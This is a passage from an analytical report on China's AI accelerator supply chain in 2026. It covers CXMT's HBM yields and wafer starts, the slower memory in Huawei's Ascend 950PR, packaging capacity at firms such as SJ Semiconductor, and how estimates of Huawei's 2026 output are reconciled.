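The two banks may be measuring different things. If 40% of the dies pass at the wafer stage and 63% of the stacks built from them work, the yield after final testing is 25%. Neither news report says what Morgan Stanley's figure includes, so CXMT could instead have improved its yield.

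The word "volume" is also open to some doubt. Downing (2026), in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, wrote on 25 November that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet, and EconoTimes described the output as limited on 7 December. A production line in its first month could fit either description.

A 40% yield would be a good start for CXMT's HBM3E. Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly began producing HBM3E in 2024 with yields of only 10 to 20% (凤凰网, *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了*, 2026), and outside estimates now put them at about 70%. CXMT aims for 50 to 70% by the second quarter of 2027. Meeting that target would bring it close to the Korean companies' current HBM3E yields, but the three leading HBM makers are already mass-producing HBM4.

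CXMT is also spending 17.1 billion yuan (about $2.6 billion) on a plant in Shanghai to stack and package the memory, but completion has slipped from mid-2026 to the end of the year, 林 reports. The company raised 57.9 billion yuan when it listed on the Shanghai stock exchange in July. TechNews' *長鑫存儲上市募資 579 億人民幣！推進下一階段 DRAM 與產能布局* (2026) lists a new DRAM process, HBM3 research and more capacity as the uses of the money. However, the listing documents included no investment in HBM equipment, according to a South Korean report cited in TechNews' *記憶體三大原廠鬆口氣？* (2026). CXMT may be paying for that equipment another way, or it may have given HBM a lower priority than ordinary DRAM when it prepared the documents.

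American controls make some machines hard to get. According to Epoch AI's list of stacking tools, the controls cover the machines that fill the vias with copper and some that etch them, but not the Japanese etching machines. Grinders face only limited restrictions, and dicing saws face none. The newest machines for joining the layers are also off limits, but Patel and colleagues think CXMT can use older, slower ones without much extra cost. They also note that in September 2025 CXMT had not yet installed the equipment to convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM.

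Other Chinese companies add little so far. Epoch AI assumes that XMC, a smaller memory maker in Wuhan, produces a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. The packaging firm JCET has shown an HBM3E design with 960 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per stack, but cannot manufacture the memory, according to Wccftech. JCET and its competitor Tongfu are building capacity to stack dies from CXMT's wafers, which the foreign memory makers do in-house.

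Huawei ships HBM of its own design without naming the source, Downing notes. 凤凰网 expects this custom version to go mainly into Ascend accelerators, while CXMT's standard version also serves other customers. Huawei's design still needs DRAM wafers, so it adds to China's supply only if the dies come from a factory that the estimates for CXMT and XMC leave out.

### From wafers to accelerators

SemiAnalysis projects how many wafers CXMT will start for HBM each month, and Epoch AI uses these projections in its own estimates:

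| End of year | HBM wafer starts a month | Share of CXMT's DRAM wafers |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | about 2% |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 8.6% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 13.1% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 20% |

The 2025 share uses Nomura's figure of 280,000 wafers a month for CXMT's total capacity. The 2026 figures imply a total of about 350,000, which Nomura expects at the end of this year.

The next calculation estimates how many accelerators these wafers can supply. It assumes a die area of 120 mm², close to the footprint of foreign HBM3E stacks, which gives 528 dies per wafer before yield losses under the formula for round wafers. It treats the middle of Reuters' range for overall yield, 25%, as the share of DRAM dies that end up in working stacks. It also assumes that each stack has eight dies, each 950DT has four stacks, and 80% of the finished packages work.

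| Step | Result for one wafer |
|---|---|
| DRAM dies on the wafer | 528 |
| Dies in working stacks, at 25% | 132 |
| Stacks of eight dies | 16.5 |
| Sets of four stacks | 4.1 |
| Working accelerators, at 80% | 3.3 |

At 30,000 wafers a month, this comes to 99,000 accelerators a month, or nearly 1.2 million a year. A yield of 40% would raise the annual figure to 1.9 million, and SK Hynix's yield of 70% would raise it to 3.3 million. The die area is uncertain because CXMT's process is less dense than the leaders', so its dies could be larger. If they were 160 mm², a wafer would have room for only 389 dies, and these accelerator totals would all fall by about a quarter.

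Huawei will get far fewer than 1.2 million sets of memory in 2026, because CXMT will reach 30,000 wafers a month only at the end of the year. Production takes five months, so accelerators finished in 2026 contain memory from wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026. If CXMT started 5,000 wafers a month until the end of 2025 and then increased steadily towards 30,000, the total for those twelve months would be about 111,000, compared with 360,000 for a full year at the final rate.

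At 16.5 stacks each, these wafers give CXMT about 1.8 million stacks, close to the 2 million that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2026. Epoch AI assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's stacks. With XMC's smaller output added, Huawei could finish about 310,000 950DTs. Epoch AI's median estimate is 240,000, which corresponds to an overall yield of about 19% with 120 mm² dies and 26% with 160 mm² dies. Both yields are close to what Reuters' sources described.

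News from the autumn suggests that even 240,000 may be too high. The 950DT needs at least HBM3-class memory, and CXMT apparently made none in volume before November. Stacks it finished in November or December would hardly have had time to reach a packaging plant, let alone a customer, by year-end. If Huawei shipped large numbers of 950DTs in 2026, much of their memory must have come from Huawei's unnamed supplier, from XMC or from abroad.

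The outlook for 2027 is better but just as uncertain. Morgan Stanley expects China's HBM3E output that year to support about 800,000 accelerators, which would still leave more than 80% of Chinese AI chips without it, according to 林. The calculation above gives a much higher figure, enough for 2 million 950DTs at 40% yield. For 2027, it counts wafers from August 2026 to July 2027, about 385,000 on the same projection.

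Newer accelerators need more memory, which likely explains part of the difference. The same wafers would support only about a million accelerators if each used eight stacks instead of four. CXMT may also start fewer wafers than SemiAnalysis expects, especially if the Shanghai plant opens late. Huawei will have to share the supply with Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and other designers. Epoch AI lowers Huawei's share to 70% in 2027 and 65% in 2028.

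Even with this growth, China stays far behind in memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese factories, and will still have 11 times as much in 2028.

### Slower memory in the 950PR

Instead of HBM, the 950PR uses memory that is probably close to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM in phones. CXMT was already making LPDDR in large quantities when the 950PR went into mass production at the start of 2026.

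The evidence for LPDDR is indirect. Epoch AI points to the low bandwidth and to a picture, apparently of the 950PR, in which the memory modules are too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Another possibility is that CXMT designed a nonstandard DRAM for Huawei.

| Accelerator | Memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 128 GB, HBM | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | 128 GB, probably similar to LPDDR | 1.6 TB/s |
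| Ascend 950DT | 96 or 144 GB, HBM | 4 TB/s |

The 950PR thus has half the bandwidth of the older 910C and 60% less than the 950DT. How much this slows the chip depends on the task. A language model first processes the whole prompt (prefill). It then produces the answer one token, meaning a word or part of a word, at a time (decode).

In prefill, the accelerator reads the model's parameters from memory once and applies them to many tokens together. In decode, it has to read them again for every new token. It also reads the KV cache, a store of intermediate results from the earlier part of the conversation.

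Both versions of the 950 can perform about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Each parameter then takes up one byte and requires two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. To keep the arithmetic units busy, an accelerator must use each parameter it reads for at least

tokens per read = operations per second ÷ (2 × bytes per second)

This gives 125 tokens for the 950DT and about 310 for the 950PR. A prompt of 2,000 tokens is well above both, so the 950PR should handle prefill almost as fast as the 950DT. In decode, a single conversation supplies only one token per read, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. If each token requires reading 50 gigabytes, the 950DT can produce at most 80 tokens per second and the 950PR at most 32.

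Operators can process many conversations at once, so that each read of the parameters produces more tokens. But each conversation has its own KV cache, which the accelerator must read separately. When conversations are long, reading these caches can take more memory bandwidth than reading the parameters, and serving more users at once then no longer makes up for slow memory.

Patel and colleagues consider LPDDR unsuitable for large-scale use of leading language models and for modern reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model generates many answers and learns from their scores. Generating those answers is mostly decode. Epoch AI is less negative, noting that Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, which has the same bandwidth as the 950PR and similar computing power, may be doing prefill work in American data centres. A data centre can use 950PRs to process prompts and accelerators with HBM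 to generate answers, but the number of HBM accelerators then still limits how many answers it can produce.

Huawei apparently doesn't want to depend on this solution for long. Its plans for Ascend accelerators up to 2029 include no more models with memory this slow, though another shortage could change that.

### Plenty of DRAM, too little HBM

The shortage of HBM seems odd given CXMT's success with ordinary DRAM. Its share of world DRAM revenue rose from 5% to 10% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research, cited in 장 (2026), *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are larger. CXMT's revenue in the first nine months of the year was 269 billion yuan (about $40 billion), according to EconoTimes.

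The same three companies held practically the whole HBM market in that quarter. Popa gives their revenue shares as 50% for SK Hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron (the total slightly exceeds 100% because of rounding).

CXMT's capacity is growing quickly too. Nomura expects it to rise from 280,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 350,000 at the end of 2026 and about 600,000 in 2030. Morgan Stanley's figures are lower, at 180,000 for 2025 and about 300,000 for 2026, according to Wallstreetcn's *中国厂商如何重塑全球存储格局？*. The banks may define capacity differently.

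According to Nomura, CXMT is adding capacity for 70,000 more wafers a month in 2026. SemiAnalysis projects that HBM wafer starts will rise by 25,000 a month, so up to 45,000 of the new wafers would go into ordinary DRAM. Chinese phone, PC and server makers can use that memory, but it doesn't help supply accelerators that need HBM.

The shortage is already hurting accelerator makers. Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their prices by 20 to 50% in September 2026 as memory costs rose, according to Popa. Cambricon's third-quarter sales fell short of expectations as its chip supply tightened.

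Memory costs alone might explain the smaller price increases but probably not the larger ones. At $15 per gigabyte, the 96 gigabytes in a 950DT cost about $1,440, or 7% of the assumed price of $20,000. For memory to add 20% to that price, its cost would have to rise by $4,000, to almost four times the original level, which is possible for HBM from unofficial channels. A 50% increase would require memory to cost nearly eight times as much as it did originally, so sellers who raised prices that much were probably also taking advantage of customers with few other places to buy.

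## Advanced packaging: joining logic and memory

China is better placed in packaging than in lithography or high-bandwidth memory. Its assembly firms are among the world's largest, and they can still buy most of the machines they need. But much of their work has little in common with packaging an accelerator, and a mistake at this last stage ruins working logic dies and memory stacks.

### From wire bonds to interposers

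Most units in China's official count probably have simple packages. A machine glues the die to a metal frame or a small board, connects the edge of the die to the outer contacts with thin wires and encloses everything in plastic. A microcontroller or a power-management chip may need only a few dozen of these wires.

An accelerator needs far more connections than fit around the edge of a die, so packaging firms use bumps, tiny metal contacts spread across the whole face of the die. Chen and Li (2025) write that the industry usually treats the change from wires to bumps as the line between ordinary and advanced packaging. Their report, *核心新股周巡礼系列 9*, is a stockbroker's digest of the prospectus of the Chinese packaging firm SJ Semiconductor.

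Packaging starts while the logic dies are still on their wafer. Needles touch each die's contacts to find the dies that don't work. The packaging firm then coats the wafer with metal, marks the position of each bump by lithography and grows the bumps by electroplating. According to SJ Semiconductor's half-year report for 2026, its smallest bumps are 12 micrometres wide and 20 apart, and a single die can have several hundred thousand.

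The interposer is made from a second, simpler wafer. The manufacturer makes copper-filled vias in it, like those in a memory stack, and adds fine wiring on top. A lithography machine can expose at most 26 by 33 mm (858 mm²) at once, so a larger interposer needs several exposures that line up at the seams.

Another machine places the logic dies face down on the interposer, with the memory stacks close beside them. Heat then melts the solder on the bumps. Nvidia's H100, for example, has one 814 mm² logic die and six positions for memory, according to SemiAnalysis. In the 80-gigabyte version, only five positions hold working stacks, and the sixth holds a dummy die.

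The packaging firm then grinds down the back of the interposer to expose the vias, adds larger bumps there and mounts the assembly on a substrate, a small board with many layers of wiring. The substrate spreads the connections far enough apart for an ordinary circuit board. SJ Semiconductor's bumps are about 130 micrometres apart at this step, or about 60 per square millimetre, compared with 2,500 between die and interposer.

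Much of what the industry calls advanced packaging involves no interposer. Chen and Li put the 2024 world market at $27.0 billion for single dies soldered face down to a board, $5.6 billion for very small packages made directly on the wafer (mostly for phones), and $8.2 billion for packages that combine several dies. A firm that announces more "advanced packaging" capacity may therefore be planning to package phone chips.

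### The cost of one bad joint

If a package has N joints that must all work, and each fails with probability q, then

package yield = (1 − q)^N ≈ e^(−N × q)

The next table applies this to an imaginary accelerator with 100,000 joints.

| Failure rate of a joint | Packages without a failed joint |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 90% |
| 1 in 450,000 | 80% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 37% |

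If one joint in 100,000 failed, a packaging firm would lose almost two-thirds of its packages. Real packages can tolerate a few failed joints, since many bumps carry power in parallel and designers can add spare connections. But one fault can break many joints at once. Silicon and the substrate expand by different amounts when they heat up, so a large package bends and whole rows of bumps can lift off.

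Packages with more dies also fail more often. To reach the 80% yield that Epoch AI assumes, a packaging firm must attach each of the 950DT's six dies and stacks with a success rate of about 96.4%, ignoring other causes of failure. At the same rate, a 910C with two logic dies and eight stacks would yield only 69%.

At an 80% packaging yield, 20 of every 100 950DT packages fail, wasting 40 good logic dies and 80 good memory stacks. Under the earlier yield assumptions, those logic dies represent less than one SMIC wafer, but the memory represents nearly five CXMT wafers. Better packaging therefore saves memory. Raising the packaging yield to 90% would increase Epoch AI's estimate of 950DTs with Chinese memory from 240,000 to 270,000 without any additional HBM.

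There seems to be no public figure for the yield of Chinese interposer packages, so the true rate could be well above or below 80%.

### Who packages Huawei's chips

China's best-known packaging firms are JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, which grew large by assembling chips for other companies. SJ Semiconductor is smaller, ranking fourth in China and tenth in the world in 2024, according to The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China’s race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026). But Chen and Li credit it with about 85% of mainland China's revenue that year from "2.5D" packaging, which places dies side by side on an interposer. A packaging firm's size is therefore a poor guide to how many accelerators it can finish.

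SMIC and JCET founded SJ Semiconductor, a packaging firm, in 2014. SMIC sold its stake for about $400 million in 2021, which many observers saw as an attempt to protect SJ Semiconductor from American sanctions. The Star reports that the two companies still work closely together.

Wang links SJ Semiconductor directly to Huawei in *SJ Semiconductor advances 3D packaging as key Huawei partner*. Market shares also suggest a link. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's AI computing output, so SJ Semiconductor could hardly have had 85% of the interposer business without Huawei's orders, unless Huawei packaged many of its own chips.

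SJ Semiconductor can mass-produce silicon interposers as large as about three full exposures, or roughly 2,570 mm². The logic and memory of Huawei's 950DT would fit easily, since they cover about 1,280 mm² if each memory stack takes up 120 mm². An accelerator with twice as much of both would need 2,560 mm², before counting any gaps between the parts. The larger packages Huawei plans would therefore soon exceed the limit. In the first half of 2026, SJ Semiconductor developed a process for packages of six exposures, which uses small silicon bridges instead of one large interposer, but it has not yet put this process into production.

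Chen and Li repeat the company's view that it is not a generation behind the world's leaders in this kind of packaging. That is hard to accept, at least on package size, because TSMC already mass-produces packages the size of 5.5 exposures, according to Wallstreetcn's *TSMC's "Mr. CoWoS"* (2026).

SJ Semiconductor's current interposer capacity is not public, but its expansion plans give an idea of scale. One project in the prospectus would add 16,000 wafers a month for packages with several dies, including some for phones. A 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 30 interposers of 1,500 mm², each of which would be large enough to hold the parts of a 950DT with some space between them. At 80% packaging yield, each wafer would produce 24 accelerators, so 1,000 wafers a month would be enough for about 290,000 accelerators a year. A quarter of the planned addition could package more than a million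 a year.

SJ Semiconductor's sales growth has slowed. Its revenue from multi-die packages rose from 86 million yuan in 2022 to 2.08 billion in 2024 and reached 1.78 billion in the first half of 2025, but in the first half of 2026 it was only 2.6% higher than a year earlier. The company's total revenue grew 38.6% in 2025, according to Huajin Securities' *盛合晶微（688820.SH） 新股覆盖研究* (2026), and 7.2% in the first half of 2026.

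This slowdown is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei's production will nearly double in 2026. Most of the increase may come in the second half, or Huawei may be using other packaging firms. The 950PR, which has no HBM, may need a cheaper package. Revenue can also stall while the number of packages grows, because some customers supply their own interposers and pay only for the work. The half-year report also mentions a tight supply of core materials for multi-die packages, but doesn't name the materials.

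Chinese firms are nevertheless building a lot of new capacity:

- SJ Semiconductor began work on a 9.8 billion yuan plant in Jiangyin in May 2026 and a 10 billion yuan plant in Shanghai in June.
- JCET plans to spend 7.8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) on another Shanghai plant, according to Yicai's *China's Biggest Chip Packaging Firm JCET Soars on USD1.2 Billion Expansion* (2026).
- Tongfu announced in January that it wanted to raise 4.4 billion yuan, as TrendForce (2026) reported, but for memory and car chips as well as computing. Its main customers include the American chip designer AMD.

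TrendForce's *Chinese Advanced Packaging Firms Kicks-Start a New Round of Capacity Expansion* (2026) counts nearly ten large projects announced between May and July, worth almost 40 billion yuan. Plants that broke ground in the summer of 2026 can't have added to that year's accelerator output.

### The machines China can still buy

The controls on machines that fill vias with copper affect interposers as well as HBM, because both need vias. Most of the other machines for joining dies and wafers are free of controls, according to Epoch AI:

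| Uncontrolled machine | What it does | Main makers |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary bonder | Holds a thin wafer on a rigid carrier | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group |
| Wafer-to-wafer bonder | Aligns and joins two whole wafers | EV Group |
| Die-to-wafer bonder | Places tested dies on a wafer | Besi, Applied Materials |
| Inspection tools | Find misaligned joints, particles and gaps | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek |

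This reading of the rules is more generous than that of Patel and colleagues, who regard the newest machines for joining memory layers as off limits. Sales figures suggest that Chinese firms can buy at least some advanced bonders. China's share of sales at the Dutch company Besi rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Besi also sells other packaging machines, so not all of this growth came from the most advanced type. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, presented its own hybrid bonding machine in March 2026.

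### Hybrid bonding and LogicFolding

Hybrid bonding avoids solder bumps, which become unreliable when they are less than about 10 micrometres apart. The manufacturer polishes two silicon oxide surfaces with embedded copper pads until they are almost perfectly flat, then presses them together. The oxide surfaces stick to each other, and heating makes the copper pads expand and fuse. Pads 10 micrometres apart give 10,000 connections per square millimetre, and pads 5 micrometres apart give 40,000.

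YMTC, a Chinese maker of flash memory, already uses hybrid bonding in its products. SJ Semiconductor has tested a complete hybrid bonding process but does not yet use it in mass production, though it already produces chips stacked with solder bumps in volume.

Huawei wants to split a processor's circuits between two layers of logic joined by hybrid bonding, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The transistors stay the same size, but more of them fit into each square millimetre of the chip's footprint. Some signals can also take a short vertical path instead of a long one across the die, which saves time and power. The first mass-produced example is the Kirin 9050 Pro, a phone processor that Huawei presented on 7 September 2026, according to Caixin's *Huawei Unveils First Mass-Produced Logic-Folding Chip in New Tri-Fold Phone* (2026).

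Huawei reports that its folded 2026 phone chip has 54% more transistors per square millimetre, uses 41% less power and reaches a 13% higher peak clock speed. Two full layers would have doubled the density, so only a little over half of the chip seems to have a second layer. Huawei's 2025 baseline of 155 million transistors per square millimetre is well above the 113 million that Ahmad and Wagner give for SMIC's N+3 process. The two sources probably count transistors differently, so Huawei's percentage increase is more useful than its absolute numbers.

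According to Epoch AI's summary of Huawei's roadmap, the Ascend 960, 970 and 980 accelerators will not use folding, and the first to use it will be the Ascend 990 in 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack logic in its accelerators two years earlier, on a much denser process.

Size is one reason for starting with phones. A wafer-to-wafer bonder joins every die on one wafer to whatever lies opposite on the other, so the yields of the two layers multiply, as in a memory stack of untested dies. At the earlier 0.26 defects per cm², and before any bonding failures, this gives:

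| Area of each layer | Yield of one layer | Yield of two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (a Huawei phone chip) | 70% | 49% |
| 400 mm² (an Ascend 950 die) | 35% | 12% |
| 800 mm² (close to the largest possible die) | 12% | under 2% |

Two layers of 400 mm² have the same yield as one flat die of 800 mm², because they contain the same total area of silicon. Folding an existing 400 mm² design into two layers of 200 mm² would therefore leave its yield at 35%, apart from bonding failures. Losses become heavy when Huawei uses the second layer to add circuits, which is the main attraction of stacking for an accelerator. It could avoid some of these losses by testing the dies before stacking them, as HBM makers do, but placing dies one by one is slower than joining whole wafers.

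Bonding is also harder over a large area, because a large die bends more and is more likely to catch a speck of dust, which can hold the surfaces apart. An accelerator uses hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone processor, so much more heat has to escape from one layer through the other. Huawei's large phone sales also let its engineers practise on many small, relatively cheap chips before they risk large ones.

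Huawei expects density to rise by only about 5% a year from 2026 to 2030, then by 37% in 2031. Epoch AI thinks a third layer may explain part of the 2031 jump. A middle layer needs vias through its silicon, so adding a third layer would depend more on the machines that the export controls cover.

### American wafers without American packages

TSMC's factory in Arizona makes advanced wafers for Nvidia that no factory in China can match. But the United States still lacks the large-scale packaging needed to turn them into accelerators. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan and South Korea dominate final assembly, testing and packaging. The dies from Arizona therefore almost certainly cross the Pacific, most likely to TSMC's packaging plants in Taiwan.

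Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a plant near TSMC's factory to close this gap. It should finish the first building in mid-2027 and start production in early 2028, with Apple and Nvidia among its main customers, according to I-Connect007's *Amkor Technology Breaks Ground on New Semiconductor Advanced Packaging and Test Campus*. Tom's Hardware's *Amkor breaks ground on Arizona advanced packaging campus* puts the possible investment at $7 billion. TSMC has also announced packaging plants in Arizona, but their timetable is less certain.

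The memory comes from abroad too. SK Hynix and Samsung, the two largest HBM makers, produce their DRAM mainly in South Korea. Micron is American but has made most of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan. Even after Amkor's plant opens, an accelerator packaged in Arizona will probably contain imported memory.

If TSMC doubled its wafer output in Arizona, American wafer statistics would rise, but an American count of packaged chips, using China's method, would not change. The world could still have more accelerators if TSMC had the capacity to package the additional dies in Taiwan.

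### Does TSMC's packaging still limit world supply?

Most of the world's leading accelerators depend on CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), TSMC's version of interposer packaging. TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity. The figures for the first three years below are estimates collected by Epoch AI, and the last comes from TrendForce (2026).

| End of year | TSMC's CoWoS capacity, wafers a month |
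|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 120,000–140,000 |

Other packaging firms could add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, bringing the total close to 200,000. Even so, investors cited by TrendForce in June put the gap between demand and supply at about 20%. They expected it to shrink to 10% by the end of the year and further in 2027.

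Larger packages help explain why several years of rapid growth in packaging capacity have not been enough. A wafer has room for about 18 square interposers with an area of three lithography exposures each, but only about 10 with an area of 5.5 exposures. If customers moved from the smaller size to the larger while TSMC doubled its wafer capacity, the number of packages would rise by only about 11%, though each could hold much more logic and memory.

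Packaging therefore still limits world supply, but less than it did, and memory is now the tighter constraint. According to Wallstreetcn, He Jun, TSMC's vice-president for advanced packaging, expects the next shortage to be in substrates made with ABF, an insulating film between their wiring layers. He thinks this shortage could become the industry's most serious bottleneck after memory. The unnamed materials that SJ Semiconductor found hard to get may well include these substrates. If so, new packaging plants in China would not be enough to increase output.

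## How many accelerators the stages yield together

In 2026, Chinese foundries could make logic dies for several million accelerators, but Chinese memory makers could supply HBM for only a few hundred thousand. Even a low estimate of advanced capacity shows this. If SMIC processes 20,000 advanced wafers a month and gets 25 pairs of working Ascend 950 dies from each, it can supply

20,000 × 12 × 25 = 6 million pairs of logic dies a year

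Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made HBM is enough for about 240,000 finished accelerators in 2026. If a fifth of packages fail, producing that many uses 300,000 sets of memory, so there are 20 pairs of logic dies for each set.

Packaging capacity is harder to estimate. Huawei finished about 800,000 accelerators in 2025, so at the same failure rate its packaging firms must have started about a million. The table uses that million as the capacity for 2026, which is probably too low.

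| Case | Logic sets | Sets of Chinese HBM | Packaging slots | Finished accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6 million | 300,000 | 1 million | 240,000 |
| Logic doubles | 12 million | 300,000 | 1 million | 240,000 |
| Packaging slots double | 6 million | 300,000 | 2 million | 240,000 |
| Chinese HBM doubles | 6 million | 600,000 | 1 million | 480,000 |

The supply of Chinese HBM could more than triple before packaging slots ran out, and grow 20-fold before logic did.

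The estimate of 6 million pairs is generous because it leaves no wafers for other chips. Huawei's phone processors and Cambricon's large chips need about 10,900 wafers a month by the earlier estimate, which leaves 9,100. The yield may also be lower than assumed. In December 2025, TrendForce put yields on SMIC's newer N+3 and N+4 processes at around 20%, which would give about 14 pairs per wafer. With both adjustments, SMIC could supply about 1.5 million pairs, still five times the number of Chinese HBM sets.

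However, that would not be plenty for Huawei's whole product range. Most Ascend 950s are the 950PR version, which needs no HBM. Epoch AI expects 1.07 million Ascend 950s of both versions in 2026, which would take about 1.3 million pairs after packaging losses and leave few wafers for older models. The binding stage may therefore differ by product, with HBM limiting the 950DT and logic limiting the 950PR.

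### Epoch AI's estimate in four parts

Huawei can make far more than 240,000 accelerators because it has other sources of memory. Epoch AI's estimate from September 2026 adds up four of them:

| Accelerator | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower substitute, probably similar to LPDDR | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled by 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
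| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 |

In this full mix, doubling the supply of Chinese HBM would raise the total by only 16%, and doubling the smuggled supply would raise it by about 5%. Doubling the supply of substitute memory could raise it by 50%, but only if SMIC had another 3,100 wafers a month available.

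For the three rows with HBM, the calculation is essentially

accelerators = HBM supply × Huawei's share × packaging yield ÷ HBM per accelerator

Huawei's assumed share is 80% of the stockpile and of smuggled memory, 75% of CXMT's output and all of XMC's. If Huawei got only 60% of CXMT's output, the 240,000 would fall to about 200,000.

The estimate depends even more on timing. Epoch AI treats SemiAnalysis's projections of CXMT's HBM wafer starts as year-end rates and applies its five-month production lag. Together, these assumptions cut the 2026 estimate for Chinese HBM to enough for 240,000 accelerators, about a quarter of the nearly one million implied by multiplying the year-end rate by twelve. If wafer starts rise steadily during 2026, a lag one month longer or shorter would lower or raise the estimate by roughly 30,000 accelerators.

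The largest part of the estimate, the 750,000 units of the 950PR, is also the weakest, because it comes from a reported plan rather than a calculation of memory supply. RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, attributed the plan in March to two insiders, who said that customers had received samples in January, mass production would begin in April, and full shipments would follow in the second half of the year. Epoch AI has mass production starting in the first quarter.

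If "mass production" in April meant that SMIC began to process wafers in volume, JP Morgan's estimate of eight months per accelerator would put the first large deliveries in December. The insiders may instead have meant packaging and assembly, in which case SMIC would have started the wafers months earlier. Even then, Huawei would have to ship about 125,000 units a month from July to December to meet the plan of 750,000, so that figure looks more like an upper limit for 2026 than a midpoint.

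Epoch AI points out that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. The match is weaker support than it seems, because the newspaper's figure is Huawei's own expectation and half of Epoch AI's total also comes from Huawei's plans.

Revenue provides a more independent check. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, based on orders already received. For 1.5 million units, that averages $8,000 each, down from about $9,300 in 2025. The lower average is plausible if the 950PR is cheaper than the 910C. But 320,000 units of the 950DT at the assumed $20,000 each would bring in $6.4 billion, leaving less than $5,000 for each of the other units, which seems too little for a 910C with two large dies and eight memory stacks. Perhaps the 950DT costs less than $20,000,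 or Huawei will deliver many of them only in 2027. Huawei may also keep some accelerators for its own cloud business without recording a sale.

The estimate also assumes that Huawei uses up its stock of foreign HBM in 2026 and that neither logic nor packaging runs short first. If either did, the HBM-based figures would be upper limits. In a bad year, Huawei might ship half of the planned 950PRs, and CXMT's memory might arrive too late for any 950DTs. The total would then be 885,000, only about a tenth more than in 2025.

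### How much of the total is domestic

The share of the 1.5 million that counts as domestic ranges from all of them to none:

| Meaning of "domestic" | Units | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Designed and sold by a Chinese company | 1,500,000 | 100% |
| Packaged in China | Presumably all | 100% |
| Chinese logic dies and Chinese memory of any kind | Up to 990,000 | 66% |
| Chinese logic dies and Chinese HBM | Up to 240,000 | 16% |
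| Made without foreign machines | None | 0% |

The 990,000 include all 950PRs, although nobody has confirmed that their memory is Chinese. The third row excludes the 910Cs because their HBM is foreign, and some probably also contain logic dies from TSMC. It also excludes the 80,000 950DTs with smuggled memory, although they have the same Chinese logic as the other 950s.

Huawei's 2025 output relied almost entirely on foreign HBM, so hardly any of it would have counted in the third row. By that measure, domestic output may have risen from almost nothing to nearly a million units in a year, while the total did not quite double. If American controls tightened further, Huawei could keep making these units most easily.

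### Why the published figures disagree

Published figures for Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of four. That year, US officials put the company's 2025 capacity at no more than 200,000 AI chips. Patel and colleagues rejected that number and forecast 805,000, close to the 800,000 that Epoch AI later estimated. Bloomberg's sources, cited in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, described plans for about 300,000 910Cs and up to a million dies.

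| Source | Year | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US officials | 2025 | At most 200,000 | Production capacity |
| Bloomberg's sources | 2025 | 300,000 910Cs; up to 1 million dies | Company plans, with dies in stock |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | Forecast of accelerators |
| Bloomberg's sources | 2026 | 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a successor; up to 1.6 million dies | Company plans, with dies in stock |
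| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | 250,000–300,000 910Cs | Limit set by CXMT's HBM |
| Wall Street Journal | 2026 | 1.5 million | Shipments Huawei expects |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Median estimate of production |

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing counts of dies with counts of packages. A 910C contains two logic dies, and the older 910B has one. The 300,000 910Cs in Bloomberg's report for 2025 would use 600,000 of the million dies. If the other 400,000 went into 910Bs, Huawei would finish 700,000 accelerators, not far from 805,000. The mix would still differ, because Patel and colleagues count 653,000 910Cs, more than twice as many as Bloomberg's sources.

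The low official figure may also have left out some accelerators. A statement about capacity could exclude those that Huawei built from its stock of TSMC dies, and an estimate based on sales to customers would miss those reserved for other uses. Gulf News reports that Huawei offered customers 200,000 910Cs in 2025 and reserved about 100,000 more for its own cloud unit and possibly state projects. Neither omission accounts for the whole difference from 805,000.

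Bloomberg's sources expected Huawei to make 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 units of a new chip with four dies each in 2026, which adds up to the 1.6 million dies. The plan included dies already in stock and relied on Huawei's own assumptions about yield. It seems to cover only accelerators with HBM. Bloomberg's total of 700,000 is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 750,000 such accelerators, which excludes the 950PR. The new chip was apparently the 950DT, which has two compute dies. Bloomberg's sources may also have counted its input/output dies, since a picture that appears to show the 950PR has such dies beside the compute dies.

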